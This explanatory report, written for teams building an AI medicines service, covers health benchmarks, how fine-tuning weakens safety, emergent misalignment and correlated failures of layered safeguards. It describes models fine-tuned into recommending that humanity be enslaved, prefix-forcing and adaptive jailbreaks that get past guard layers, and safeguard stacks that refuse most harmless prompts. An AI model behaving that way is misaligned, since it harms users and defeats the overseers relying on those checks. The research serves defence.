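HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, measures how models respond in 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, which gives points for what a good answer should contain and deducts them for harmful or unhelpful content. A grading model applies the rubric, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. For the warfarin patient who asks about ibuprofen, a rubric might give points for naming the bleeding risk and for asking whether the patient has already taken any, and deduct points for suggesting a dose.

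The raw scores for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 in the table come from results OpenAI published with its open-weight gpt-oss models, and the other figures come from the two system cards. HealthBench Professional is a newer test based on clinicians' work.

| Model | Type of score | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Raw | 32.0 | 0.0 | – |
| o1 | Raw | 41.8 | 7.9 | – |
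| o3 | Raw | 59.8 | 31.6 | – |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | Raw | – | 46.2 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Length-adjusted | 56.5 | 31.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Length-adjusted | 57.0 | 33.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Length-adjusted | 58.3 | 36.6 | 64.7 |

OpenAI now adjusts scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to earn points, even if a patient would find it less useful. On HealthBench Professional, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its raw score of 68.2 falls by about 3.5 points to 64.7.

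The raw and adjusted scores aren't directly comparable. GPT-5 appears to beat GPT-6 Astra on the hard questions, and Astra's raw score there is 34.2, even lower than its adjusted score. Astra's answers to those questions averaged only about 1,700 characters, which may account for much of the difference. Within each type of score, every generation did better than the one before.

Scores on the original HealthBench have nearly stopped improving. OpenAI believes the test is approaching a noise ceiling, a level above which score differences no longer reflect differences in quality, and recommends HealthBench Professional for comparing the best models. That advice may not suit a team choosing a model for patients, since a test based on clinicians' work may not show whether an answer is clear to someone without medical training.

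OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 sample answers, and whose feedback becomes rubrics. It also reports that, in actual use, the share of health answers with at least one suspected factual error fell by 71% in two months. The announcement gives no starting rate, so readers cannot tell how many errors remain.

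Newer models are better at health questions, but they also differ in size, data and reasoning ability, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from training good behaviour into them. Jagadeesh and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They compared two models that differed only in 5% of their training data, and the one with the trait data scored higher on HealthBench.

The earlier MedSafetyBench paper, from 2024, introduced a set of 1,800 harmful medical requests with safe answers, based on the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. It found that publicly available medical models fell short of those principles, and that fine-tuning them only to imitate the safe answers made them safer without reducing their medical ability.

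### Inspecting, correcting and auditing

Nobody can read a rule about warfarin in a model's weights the way a pharmacist can read one in a system prompt or a programmer can read one in a fixed check. This is because training spreads its effects over billions of numbers that also affect everything else the model does.

Good answers don't show that a model has learned what its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A language model can pick up the wrong cue from training data, as it can from examples in its prompt, and test questions that contain the same cue won't reveal the mistake.

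It is also hard to correct one behaviour without affecting others. If the advice on a medicine changes, the pharmacy chain can replace a leaflet or edit a line of the prompt in minutes. To change what the model learned in training, someone has to prepare new data, train the model again and repeat every test, including tests on subjects the new data doesn't cover. The tests have to be repeated because training can make a model worse in some areas, as happened with Jagadeesh and colleagues' model on three evaluations.

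An auditor can test how a trained model behaves but cannot prove that it will always behave that way. Suppose the medicines service answers 1,000 test questions without a dangerous error. If its true error rate were $p$, the chance of that result would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 0.3%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with up to about 300 dangerous answers in 100,000. This limit holds only if patients' questions resemble the test questions.

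Results can differ sharply between tests of the same behaviour. OpenAI used an automated attacker to train GPT-6 Astra to resist planted text, and the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own evaluation. The security firm Gray Swan used a different set of attacks and allowed 15 attempts at each scenario. At least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results show progress, but an auditor who saw only the first would underestimate the remaining risk.

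### What a product team can do

Most product teams influence trained behaviour mainly by choosing a model, and should compare several on their own test questions before they do.

A team can also ask the developer for help. A pharmacy chain that reports a dangerous pattern, with twenty examples, may see an improvement in a later model, but it can't decide when that happens or check what changed. A large customer may be able to negotiate more. For example, OpenAI may sometimes provide dedicated capacity so that a customer can keep using a model after its general shutdown.

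Fine-tuning gives the team more direct control, but OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs.

Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, that date is 14 January 2027, eight days after the last new fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI's deprecations page dates the notice to 14 October, three months ahead, although OpenAI sets a minimum of six months for generally available models on the same page. A medicines service built on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would have three months to move to another model and validate it.

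Other developers have offered fine-tuning through cloud platforms. Amazon's platform made it available for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in 2024, and Google's platform made it available for Gemini 2.5 models in 2025. Those models are now old, so a team should confirm which current models it can fine-tune, and for how long, before designing a product around fine-tuning.

The pharmacy chain can avoid this dependence by downloading an open-weight model, which it can fine-tune on its own computers and keep for as long as it likes. It then takes over work that a developer would otherwise do, including checking that fine-tuning has not damaged the model's safety training.

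### When harmless fine-tuning weakens safety

In 2023, Qi and colleagues spent less than 20 cents fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, after which the model complied with almost any harmful request. Product teams have little reason to train on harmful examples, but the researchers found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened safety, to a lesser extent.

A second study by Qi and colleagues, in 2024, helped to explain why safety training was so easy to undo. In the models they examined, this training had mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer. An answer that began "I can't help with that" naturally continued as a refusal. But if an attacker forced the answer to begin with "Sure, here is", the model often continued with the harmful content, because safety training had barely changed what it would write after such an opening.

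Fine-tuning on harmless data can shift those same few tokens. Suppose the pharmacy chain trains a model on 2,000 approved answers, nearly all of which begin by answering the question directly. The model learns to start that way, and may do so even when someone asks which tablets would cause a death that looked natural.

Qi and colleagues tested two remedies. One trained the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, so that it learned to recover. The other limited how much fine-tuning could change the first few tokens. Both made the models more robust. Developers have also moved away from training that concentrates on refusals. For GPT-5, OpenAI used *safe-completions*, which judges the whole answer and rewards the model for giving as much help as the safety policy allows.

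Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning has to make models less safe. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of safety as a trade-off and derives theoretical limits on it, which depend partly on how similar the safety data used in fine-tuning are to the original safety data. Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage. When they fine-tuned Llama models on harmless data, adjusting the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the number of examples per step and the number of steps reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% without making the models less useful. Averaging the weights during training also preserved safety, because it kept the model closer to its starting point.

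The two positions are compatible. Careful settings can prevent much of the loss, but 5% is still too high for a medicines service to rely on the model alone. Customers using a developer's self-service platform may also be unable to change all of these settings.

An average safety score can hide damage from fine-tuning. Suppose that before fine-tuning, each of 100 dangerous questions has a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer. Afterwards, 95 of them have a 5% chance and the other five always get one. The expected number of harmful answers falls from 10 to 9.75, even though the model has become much less safe on those five questions. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes a training method that limits how often safety gets worse, rather than the average loss. A team without such a method can still compare the answers to each dangerous question before and after fine-tuning.

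### Emergent misalignment

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning on narrowly bad data can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that the assistant did not mention. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that recommended enslaving humanity.

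In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The misaligned model seems to have learned from the apparent willingness to harm the user as well as from the flaws themselves.

Fine-tuning a model on wrong medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports also causes misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the same datasets do not cause comparable misalignment, so the effect differs from the gradual loss of safety in ordinary fine-tuning. According to *Not All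 Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice produces models that give directly harmful recommendations.

One explanation is that the model has learned about many kinds of character from its original training text. Bad medical advice fits a careless or malicious adviser better than a careful one who is wrong only about medicine, so training on it may strengthen that whole character. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects.

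The papers also disagree about how common the problem is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model families and sizes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both of them very large. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "consistently", since a model that misbehaves after some training runs but not others would not count. Even an occasional effect is a reason for a product team to check every fine-tuned model.

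The models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* learned their intended task before they became broadly misaligned. Stopping training early therefore avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Lowering the learning rate, which is an option when a developer doesn't give access to intermediate versions, removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

Cleaning the data also helps, and correcting bad answers may work better than deleting them. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-14B was trained on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. Replacing a quarter of the bad answers with correct answers to the same questions cut the rate of misalignment by about a third, while deleting them had little measurable effect. Rewording the bad answers without correcting the advice brought no clear benefit. If the pharmacy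 chain finds errors in some of its training answers, it should have a pharmacist correct them rather than delete them, because other errors probably remain and the corrections may help counteract them.

Corrections can also partly repair a model after the damage. A short round of training on corrected medical answers worked better than the same amount of training on ordinary chat, even when the corrections covered different questions. Another approach, steering, adjusts the model's internal numbers as it writes, without changing its weights. In the financial advice experiment, steering towards honesty reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, still far too many for any product.

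Developers can try to make models resistant to misalignment before fine-tuning, but the results depend on the method. One method, *alignment pretraining*, adds text about well-behaved AI to a base model's training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models trained this way behaved better at first, but all of them became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

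Reward training looked more promising. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, the score on general alignment questions (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell by 0.46 for a model without reward training and by only 0.07 for their trait-trained model. But because the first model had no reward training at all, the protection may not have come from the traits. HealthBench scores fell by almost as much in the trait-trained model (0.31) as in the other (0.35). The training mostly protected behaviour outside medicine, so it would do little to protect a pharmacy's patients.

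*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes research on three common remedies for misalignment caused by bad training data: diluting the bad data with good, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model ties the behaviour to the instruction. All three made models look safe in general tests, but the misalignment remained when prompts resembled the original training context. After fine-tuning a model, the pharmacy chain should therefore test it on both general safety questions and questions that share the format and medicines of its training data.

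## Whether stacked layers fail together

A second layer helps only when it catches cases the first one misses, so a product team needs to know how often its layers miss the same cases.

### The joint miss rate of two layers

Take a large set of cases that a product should stop, and run two layers on each of them. Let $X_1$ be 1 when layer 1 misses a case and 0 when it catches it, and define $X_2$ in the same way for layer 2. The averages of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product $X_1X_2$ is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate $P$. The failure correlation is, by definition,

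$$\rho = \frac{P - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

The numerator measures how much more often both layers miss than they would if their misses were unrelated. The denominator scales the result so that two layers with identical misses score 1. Rearranging gives

$$P = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Multiplying the two miss rates is therefore correct only when $\rho = 0$. Suppose two layers in the medicines service each miss 10% of dangerous answers. Together they miss 1% if $\rho$ is 0, 4.6% if it is 0.4, and 10% if it is 1. At 0.4, the second layer still cuts the misses by more than half, but a team that multiplied the rates would expect less than a quarter of the actual misses. The correlation can also be slightly negative, which means the layers tend to miss different cases.

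A low correlation can be misleading when one layer is much weaker than the other. If one layer misses 5% of cases and the other misses 50%, the correlation can't exceed 0.23. The correlation reaches 0.23 when the weak layer misses every case the strong one misses, and so adds nothing.

Correlated failures matter more when there are more layers. Suppose that 5% of cases are so unusual that all ten of Dung and Mai's layers miss them, and that each layer independently misses enough of the remaining cases to bring its total to 10%. The correlation between any two layers is only 0.47, but all ten together still miss slightly more than 5% of cases, compared with one in ten billion if their failures were fully independent. Adding a hundred more layers like these would not bring the rate below 5%.

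### Why separate layers make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem with critical systems. Some proposed having several teams write the same program separately and choosing the output by vote, assuming that the teams would make mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

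In a million random tests, six of the 27 programs never failed and the others each succeeded more than 99% of the time. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

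Shared difficulty is enough to cause this, even if the programs have nothing else in common. *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*, from 1985, models such coincident errors mathematically. Suppose each case has its own difficulty $\theta$, the chance that any one layer misses it, and that the layers are otherwise unrelated. Both layers then miss that case with probability $\theta^2$, and averaging over all cases gives

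$$P = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

where $p$ is the average miss rate. The joint miss rate equals the simple product only if every case is equally hard. Patients' questions vary enormously, from plain ones about paracetamol to rambling ones with a symptom buried in the middle. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, concluded that engineers cannot assume independence between versions of a program and have to assess the actual dependence, which is hard.

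Language models trained by different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

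$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2,$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The panel's majority vote matched the majority of 100 people 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% in a simulation of independent judges. When all nine judges agreed, they still differed from the human majority on 9% of items. Some of those items were ambiguous, and the standard was majority opinion, so judges checking plain facts might do better. Still, if a law firm uses three models to check whether a case supports an argument and all three answers are yes, that agreement is weaker evidence than the firm might think.

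### A rule layer and four judges

In a stack of safeguards, unlike in a vote, any one layer can stop a bad case. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often the layers in such a stack missed the same bad cases. The layers guarded an AI agent that can run commands on a company's computers, where a single bad action might delete a database or publish a password. Each layer read the proposed action before the agent carried it out.

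Yang tested five layers on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One layer was a fixed check with 174 text patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5.

| Pair of layers | Miss rate of each | Joint miss rate if unrelated | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 cases) |
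| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 cases) |

Putting these figures into the formula gives a correlation of about –0.02 for the rule layer and Opus, and 0.43 for Haiku and Opus. The other pairs followed the same pattern. The correlation was statistically significant for all six pairs of judges, but for none of the four pairs that combined the rule layer with a judge.

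Using judges from different companies did not help much. Yang added a DeepSeek judge for two of the three sets of actions. Its misses correlated with those of GPT-5.5 and the Claude models about as strongly as the Claude models' misses correlated with one another.

The pattern of shared misses was more stable than the individual miss rates. When Yang collected the judges' verdicts again under different conditions, the judges still tended to miss the same cases, and the rule layer's misses still didn't tend to overlap with theirs. But Claude Sonnet, recorded as the same version, wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 6 before. Yang also found that the service had answered 50 of 112 batches with Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 5. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was the record of which model had replied.

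The result for the rule layer is tentative because it rests on seven joint misses, and Yang's formal tests could not establish independence. One set of 129 dangerous actions produced no joint misses between the rule layer and any judge, but that is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.3%. The rule layer and all the actions came from Yang's project, and the project team had used two of the three sets to tune or repair the rules. On a set about cloud systems, which the rules did not cover, the rule layer missed 52.9% of dangerous actions.

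Yang also tested the layers on 598 risky pieces of code collected by another team. Every layer missed most of them, and for pairs that included the rule layer, the misses were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. The clear separation between the layers' misses in the main test may therefore depend on having rules that suit the cases.

People wrote or generated these actions in advance, and nobody adapted them to get past the layers. An attacker who knew the 174 patterns would look for actions that both the rules and the judges miss, so the 1.3% does not predict how often such an attacker would succeed.

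### Counting a stack in equivalent layers

A joint miss rate on its own doesn't show how much of the hoped-for benefit a stack delivers. Yang therefore defines a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*. If $n$ unrelated layers each miss a share $g$ of cases, all of them miss the same case with probability $g^n$. Setting this equal to the measured joint miss rate $P$ and solving for $n$ gives

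$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}.$$

For two layers, $g$ is the geometric mean of their miss rates, $\sqrt{p_1p_2}$. For the rule layer and Opus, it is $\sqrt{0.134 \times 0.105} \approx 0.119$, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.0125}{\ln 0.119} \approx 2.1.$$

Haiku and Opus both miss 10.5%, so $g$ is 0.105 and

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.052}{\ln 0.105} \approx 1.3.$$

The rule layer and Opus together are equivalent to two unrelated layers, while the two judges together are equivalent to about one and a third. Across all the pairs, the equivalent was 1.2 to 1.6 unrelated layers for two judges and 1.8 to 2.1 for the rule layer with one judge.

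Two layers that overlap completely can still have an $n$ above 1 if their miss rates differ. With complete overlap, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so the joint miss rate equals the stronger layer's miss rate. The effect is small for the rule layer and Opus, which would score 1.06 with complete overlap. It is much larger for a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that Yang also tested, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions. Paired with a judge, the blocklist would score at least 1.83 whichever actions it caught, so its measured scores of 1.91 to 1.97 mean very little.

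A high score doesn't make a stack safe either. Two layers that fail independently and each miss half of all cases score exactly 2, but together they still miss a quarter of cases, far more than a single layer that misses 5%.

A layer's accuracy when measured alone was also a poor guide to its value in the stack. An extra set of rules for cloud systems reduced the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but every stack of three judges had already caught all the additional cases. For the medicines service, this suggests that the most useful new rule is one that catches something the classifiers miss, such as an interaction between two drugs with unfamiliar brand names. Dung and Mai similarly recommend that researchers prioritize safety techniques whose failures are uncorrelated with those of the leading techniques.

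### Is an escalation a catch or a miss?

Yang's layers could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or escalate it for human review. An escalated action has been neither blocked nor carried out. Among the four judges, GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the Claude models escalated between 2 and 17.

If an escalation counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed only 1.4% of dangerous actions and was easily the best judge. If it counts as a miss, the figure was 9.8%, close to the others. The choice also changes the apparent value of adding GPT-5.5 to a stack:

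| Layers | Missed by all, if escalation is a catch | Missed by all, if escalation is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 35 |
| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 26 | 32 |
| Haiku, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 | 5 | 19 |
| Haiku, Opus, Sonnet and the rule layer | 4 | 4 |
| All five | 2 | 2 |

A third Claude judge caught only three more cases, whether or not escalations counted as catches. GPT-5.5 looks almost as valuable as the rule layer when they count, and much less valuable when they don't. Yang lists five conclusions that changed with the counting rule, and in all five, counting escalations as catches favoured the judge that escalated most.

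The right count depends on who receives the escalations. If a pharmacist at the medicines service reviews each one and stops nine in ten of the dangerous ones, a judge with GPT-5.5's record would let through its 8 outright misses and about 5 of the 47 escalations, or 2.3% of all dangerous cases. If the queue is unstaffed at night and the software releases an answer after ten minutes, all 47 escalations get through and the rate is 9.8%. The pharmacist is also a layer with a miss rate, and Yang had no data on human reviewers. A team should report the number of escalations separately, so that readers of its test results can do this calculation with realistic staffing.

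### Same behaviours, same prompts, assembled stack

An attacker who adapts to each safeguard makes correlation harder to define, because each layer ends up facing different text. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three questions that people often confuse:

| Question | What stays the same | Example in the medicines service |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviours | The harmful goal, while the attacker rewrites the request for each layer | Can someone get help with a poisoning past the guard classifier with one wording, and past the system prompt with another? |
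| Same prompts | The exact text | Does a single wording get past both? |
| Assembled stack | Nothing, because the attacker works on the finished product | Does anyone get that help from the live service? |

The formula for the joint miss rate applies when the layers are tested on the same prompts. A team need not worry about a high correlation between layers on the same behaviours if each layer blocks the wording that gets past the other. The team can't predict how the assembled stack will perform from either measurement, because one layer can change the text that the next one receives.

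Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023. Vicuna gives harmful answers fairly readily, and Llama 2 refuses a great deal. The safeguards were two filters for unusual text, a guard classifier, two probes that read the model's internal numbers, a safety prompt, and a voting layer that runs several altered copies of a request and returns an answer from the majority. An automated attacker that knew which safeguard it faced tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, in three separate runs. These are the results for Vicuna:

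| Safeguards | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers to the adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 74% |
| Safety prompt | 3% | 75% |
| Voting layer | 3% | 65% |
| Guard classifier | 0% | 3% |
| All except the guard classifier | – | 57% |
| All seven | – | 2% |

The safety prompt helped a little when people asked plainly, but not against an attacker who adapted. The guard classifier provided nearly all the protection. Adding six more layers to it reduced the attacker's success rate from 3% to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

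The guard's 3% also depended on the attacker. A different automated attacker, with about a thirtieth as many tries, got harmful answers past it 19% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed say the guard stopped 81% of those attempts, but this overstates its effect, because the same attacker succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard. Comparing the 19% with the 22% may slightly understate the guard's effect, because the attacker searched for longer when a safeguard was present.

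On the same behaviours, pairs of the other six safeguards had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. Much of the correlation between safeguards therefore came from the requests rather than from a shared weakness, because the model gives some harmful answers more readily than others.

On the same prompts, one filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1. Neither blocked any of the 800 attack prompts, so both passed on whatever the unprotected model wrote. A team that saw only the correlation might wrongly conclude that the two work but share a blind spot. Running the unprotected model on the same prompts would show that neither had any effect.

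Separate tests of the safeguards underestimated how often attacks would succeed against the full stack. The attacker beat all six weaker safeguards on 47% of requests when it faced them one at a time, but succeeded on 57% when it faced them together. Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given a much worse prediction, about 14%, partly because each rate includes the same underlying model's refusals, which multiplying counts six times. The prediction was also too low on Llama 2, where the six safeguards together let through 6.3% instead of the predicted 1.3%.

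Both models are small and three years old, so none of these percentages would carry over to a current product. The study also can't confirm or refute Yang's finding about fixed rules, because the only safeguard that used no model, a filter for odd characters and words, hardly ever blocked anything on Vicuna. A layer can therefore work very differently from the others and still add almost nothing.

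### How false refusals add up

A bad case has to get past every layer, but one layer is enough to turn away a harmless request. If two layers falsely refuse shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of harmless requests, the stack refuses

$$F = f_1 + f_2 - \Big[f_1f_2 + \rho\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}\Big],$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between their false refusals. The term in brackets is the share that both refuse, which the sum $f_1+f_2$ would otherwise count twice. If each layer refuses 5%, the stack refuses 9.75% when their refusals are unrelated and 5% when they are identical. Correlation makes a stack miss more bad cases, but it also means fewer false refusals.

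Alotaibi and Ahmed measured these refusals on Vicuna with two sets of harmless prompts. One set had 100 prompts written as counterparts to the harmful requests, and the other had 400 from a separate test of excessive refusal.

| Share of harmless prompts refused | Counterparts to harmful requests | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna with no safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| With the guard classifier only | 26% | 35% |
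| With the safety prompt only | 39% | 86% |
| Predicted: refused by at least one layer tested alone | 60% | 90% |
| Predicted: if the layers' refusals were unrelated | 81% | 97% |
| Measured: all seven together | 83% | 99.5% |

The layers often refused the same prompts, so the prediction from their actual refusals was 60% rather than 81%. But the assembled stack refused 83% of the 100 prompts, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own. The safety prompt and the voting layer change what the model writes instead of just blocking it, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

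The full stack of seven layers gave almost no more protection than the guard classifier alone, and it refused far more harmless prompts. The guard classifier let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of their harmless counterparts, while the full stack let through 2% and refused 83%. On Llama 2, the full stack stopped all 300 attacks but also refused every harmless prompt in both sets.

Ordinary patients would not see refusal rates like these, because both sets are deliberately difficult. Still, the medicines service gets many harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and a rate measured on general text can greatly understate how often a probe blocks them. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one probe's threshold to block 1% of general instructions, but it then blocked 26% of the harmless counterparts. The pharmacy chain should therefore run the complete stack on its patients' own questions, then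 remove one layer at a time and measure how misses and false refusals change.

### Hard cases or shared blind spots

Two judges may miss the same action because it would be hard for any judge, or because similar training has given them the same blind spot. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by scoring how difficult each case is and checking how much correlation remains among cases of similar difficulty. The answers vary widely:

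- For Yang's judges, difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which other layers supplied the difficulty score and how escalations counted.
- For the safeguards on Vicuna, apart from the guard classifier, it explained 71% or 83% of the correlation, depending on the statistical method. On Llama 2 it explained 34%.
- For Kohli's panel, it explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall in accuracy on the main set of questions.

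Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, while the other two studies measured it by how often AI systems failed. A sentence that people find easy can be hard for every model, which may account for some of the gap. But a score based on other models' failures counts any blind spot those models share with the two judges as difficulty. Neither Yang nor Alotaibi and Ahmed could fully separate shared blind spots from difficulty.

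The joint miss rate doesn't show why the layers failed together, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the medicines service's two classifiers both pass an answer that omits an interaction because the patient used an unfamiliar brand name, a fixed check with a complete list of names would catch it. If they both pass routine advice to a patient who mentions black stools while asking about a vitamin, a third classifier may also miss the problem, and the service may need to ask a follow-up question or involve a pharmacist. Someone has to read the cases that every layer missed to choose the remedy. There may be few of these, as the two Claude judges with the 5.2% joint miss rate both missed 29 cases.

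## What each layer costs to build, run and change

A layer that catches only a few extra cases can still be worth adding if it takes little time and money to build, run and change. Building a layer takes staff time and sometimes training data, and running it takes computing power or more staff time. The team also has to test the product again whenever it changes a layer. A layer's errors count against it too, whether it misses a dangerous answer or blocks a patient's ordinary question.

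The table compares these four costs for the medicines service at a million requests a month. The running costs come from the budget below.

| Layer | Build | Run, per month | Change | Main cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Hours of writing and testing | $200 | Minutes to edit, then retesting | Persistent users get around them |
| Examples | A pharmacist approves each one | $240 | Minutes to edit, then retesting | The model copies the wrong pattern |
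| Guard classifier | A written policy, plus training data for a small classifier | $260 for two checks | Edit a judge's prompt or retrain a small classifier | False refusals |
| Fixed checks | Programming and a reliable table of interactions | Almost nothing, apart from redrafts | Edit the code or table, then retest | Dangers outside the rule get through |
| Fine-tuning | Approved answers, training and validation | Depends on the price of tuned models | New data, training and validation | Weaker safety on other subjects |
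| Human review | Recruiting and training pharmacists | 1,000 hours of work | Retrain the staff | Slow answers and hasty approvals |

Researchers usually measure only the computing a safeguard needs. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of defences against jailbreaks, defines a defence's overhead as the extra tokens, time and memory it needs. It sorts 20 defences by when that overhead arises. Seven require the developer to do extra training before anyone uses the model. Ten are single-pass, adding one round of work to each request. The other three are iterative, adding several rounds per request.

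An iterative defence can be very expensive. For example, a voting layer that ran ten altered copies of every request would multiply the cost of running the model by about ten. The review's definition of overhead excludes staff time, which is the largest cost in the medicines service.

### A monthly budget

Suppose the medicines service runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced Anthropic model, and uses the much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 as its guard. The system prompt has 2,000 tokens, and eight examples of 300 tokens each add another 2,400. The patient's question, medication record and leaflet passages together come to 1,500 tokens, and the answer is 300 tokens long. The guard reads a 1,000-token policy twice, first with the question alone and then with the question and answer.

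The system prompt and examples are the same in every request, so the platform can process them once and reuse the result, a technique called *prompt caching*. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $0.10 per million tokens read from the cache.

The monthly cost is

$$C = N\left(\frac{F\,p_{\text{cache}} + V\,p_{\text{in}} + A\,p_{\text{out}}}{10^6} + g\right) + N\,e\,\frac{m}{60}\,w.$$

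Here $N$ is the number of requests. Each request has $F$ fixed tokens read from the cache, $V$ tokens that vary and $A$ tokens of answer. Each $p$ is a price per million tokens. The guard costs $g$ per request. A share $e$ of requests goes to a pharmacist, who spends $m$ minutes on each at an hourly cost of $w$.

If 2% of requests go to a pharmacist and each takes three minutes to review, the reviews take 1,000 hours a month. The table uses an assumed cost to the chain of $60 per pharmacist hour.

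| Item | Amount | Price | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, cached | 2,000 tokens per request | $0.10 per million | $200 |
| Eight examples, cached | 2,400 tokens per request | $0.10 per million | $240 |
| Question, record and leaflet passages | 1,500 tokens per request | $2 per million | $3,000 |
| Answer | 300 tokens per request | $10 per million | $3,000 |
| Guard checks, text read | 2,500 tokens per request | $0.10 per million | $250 |
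| Guard checks, verdicts | 20 tokens per request | $0.50 per million | $10 |
| **All computing** | | | **$6,700** |
| **Escalation** | 1,000 hours | $60 per hour | **$60,000** |

Writing the prompt to the cache once an hour would add about $13. Escalation makes up 90% of the total cost, and it would cost more than the computing as long as a pharmacist costs more than $6.70 an hour. Handling the escalations would take six or seven full-time pharmacists, and probably more to cover nights.

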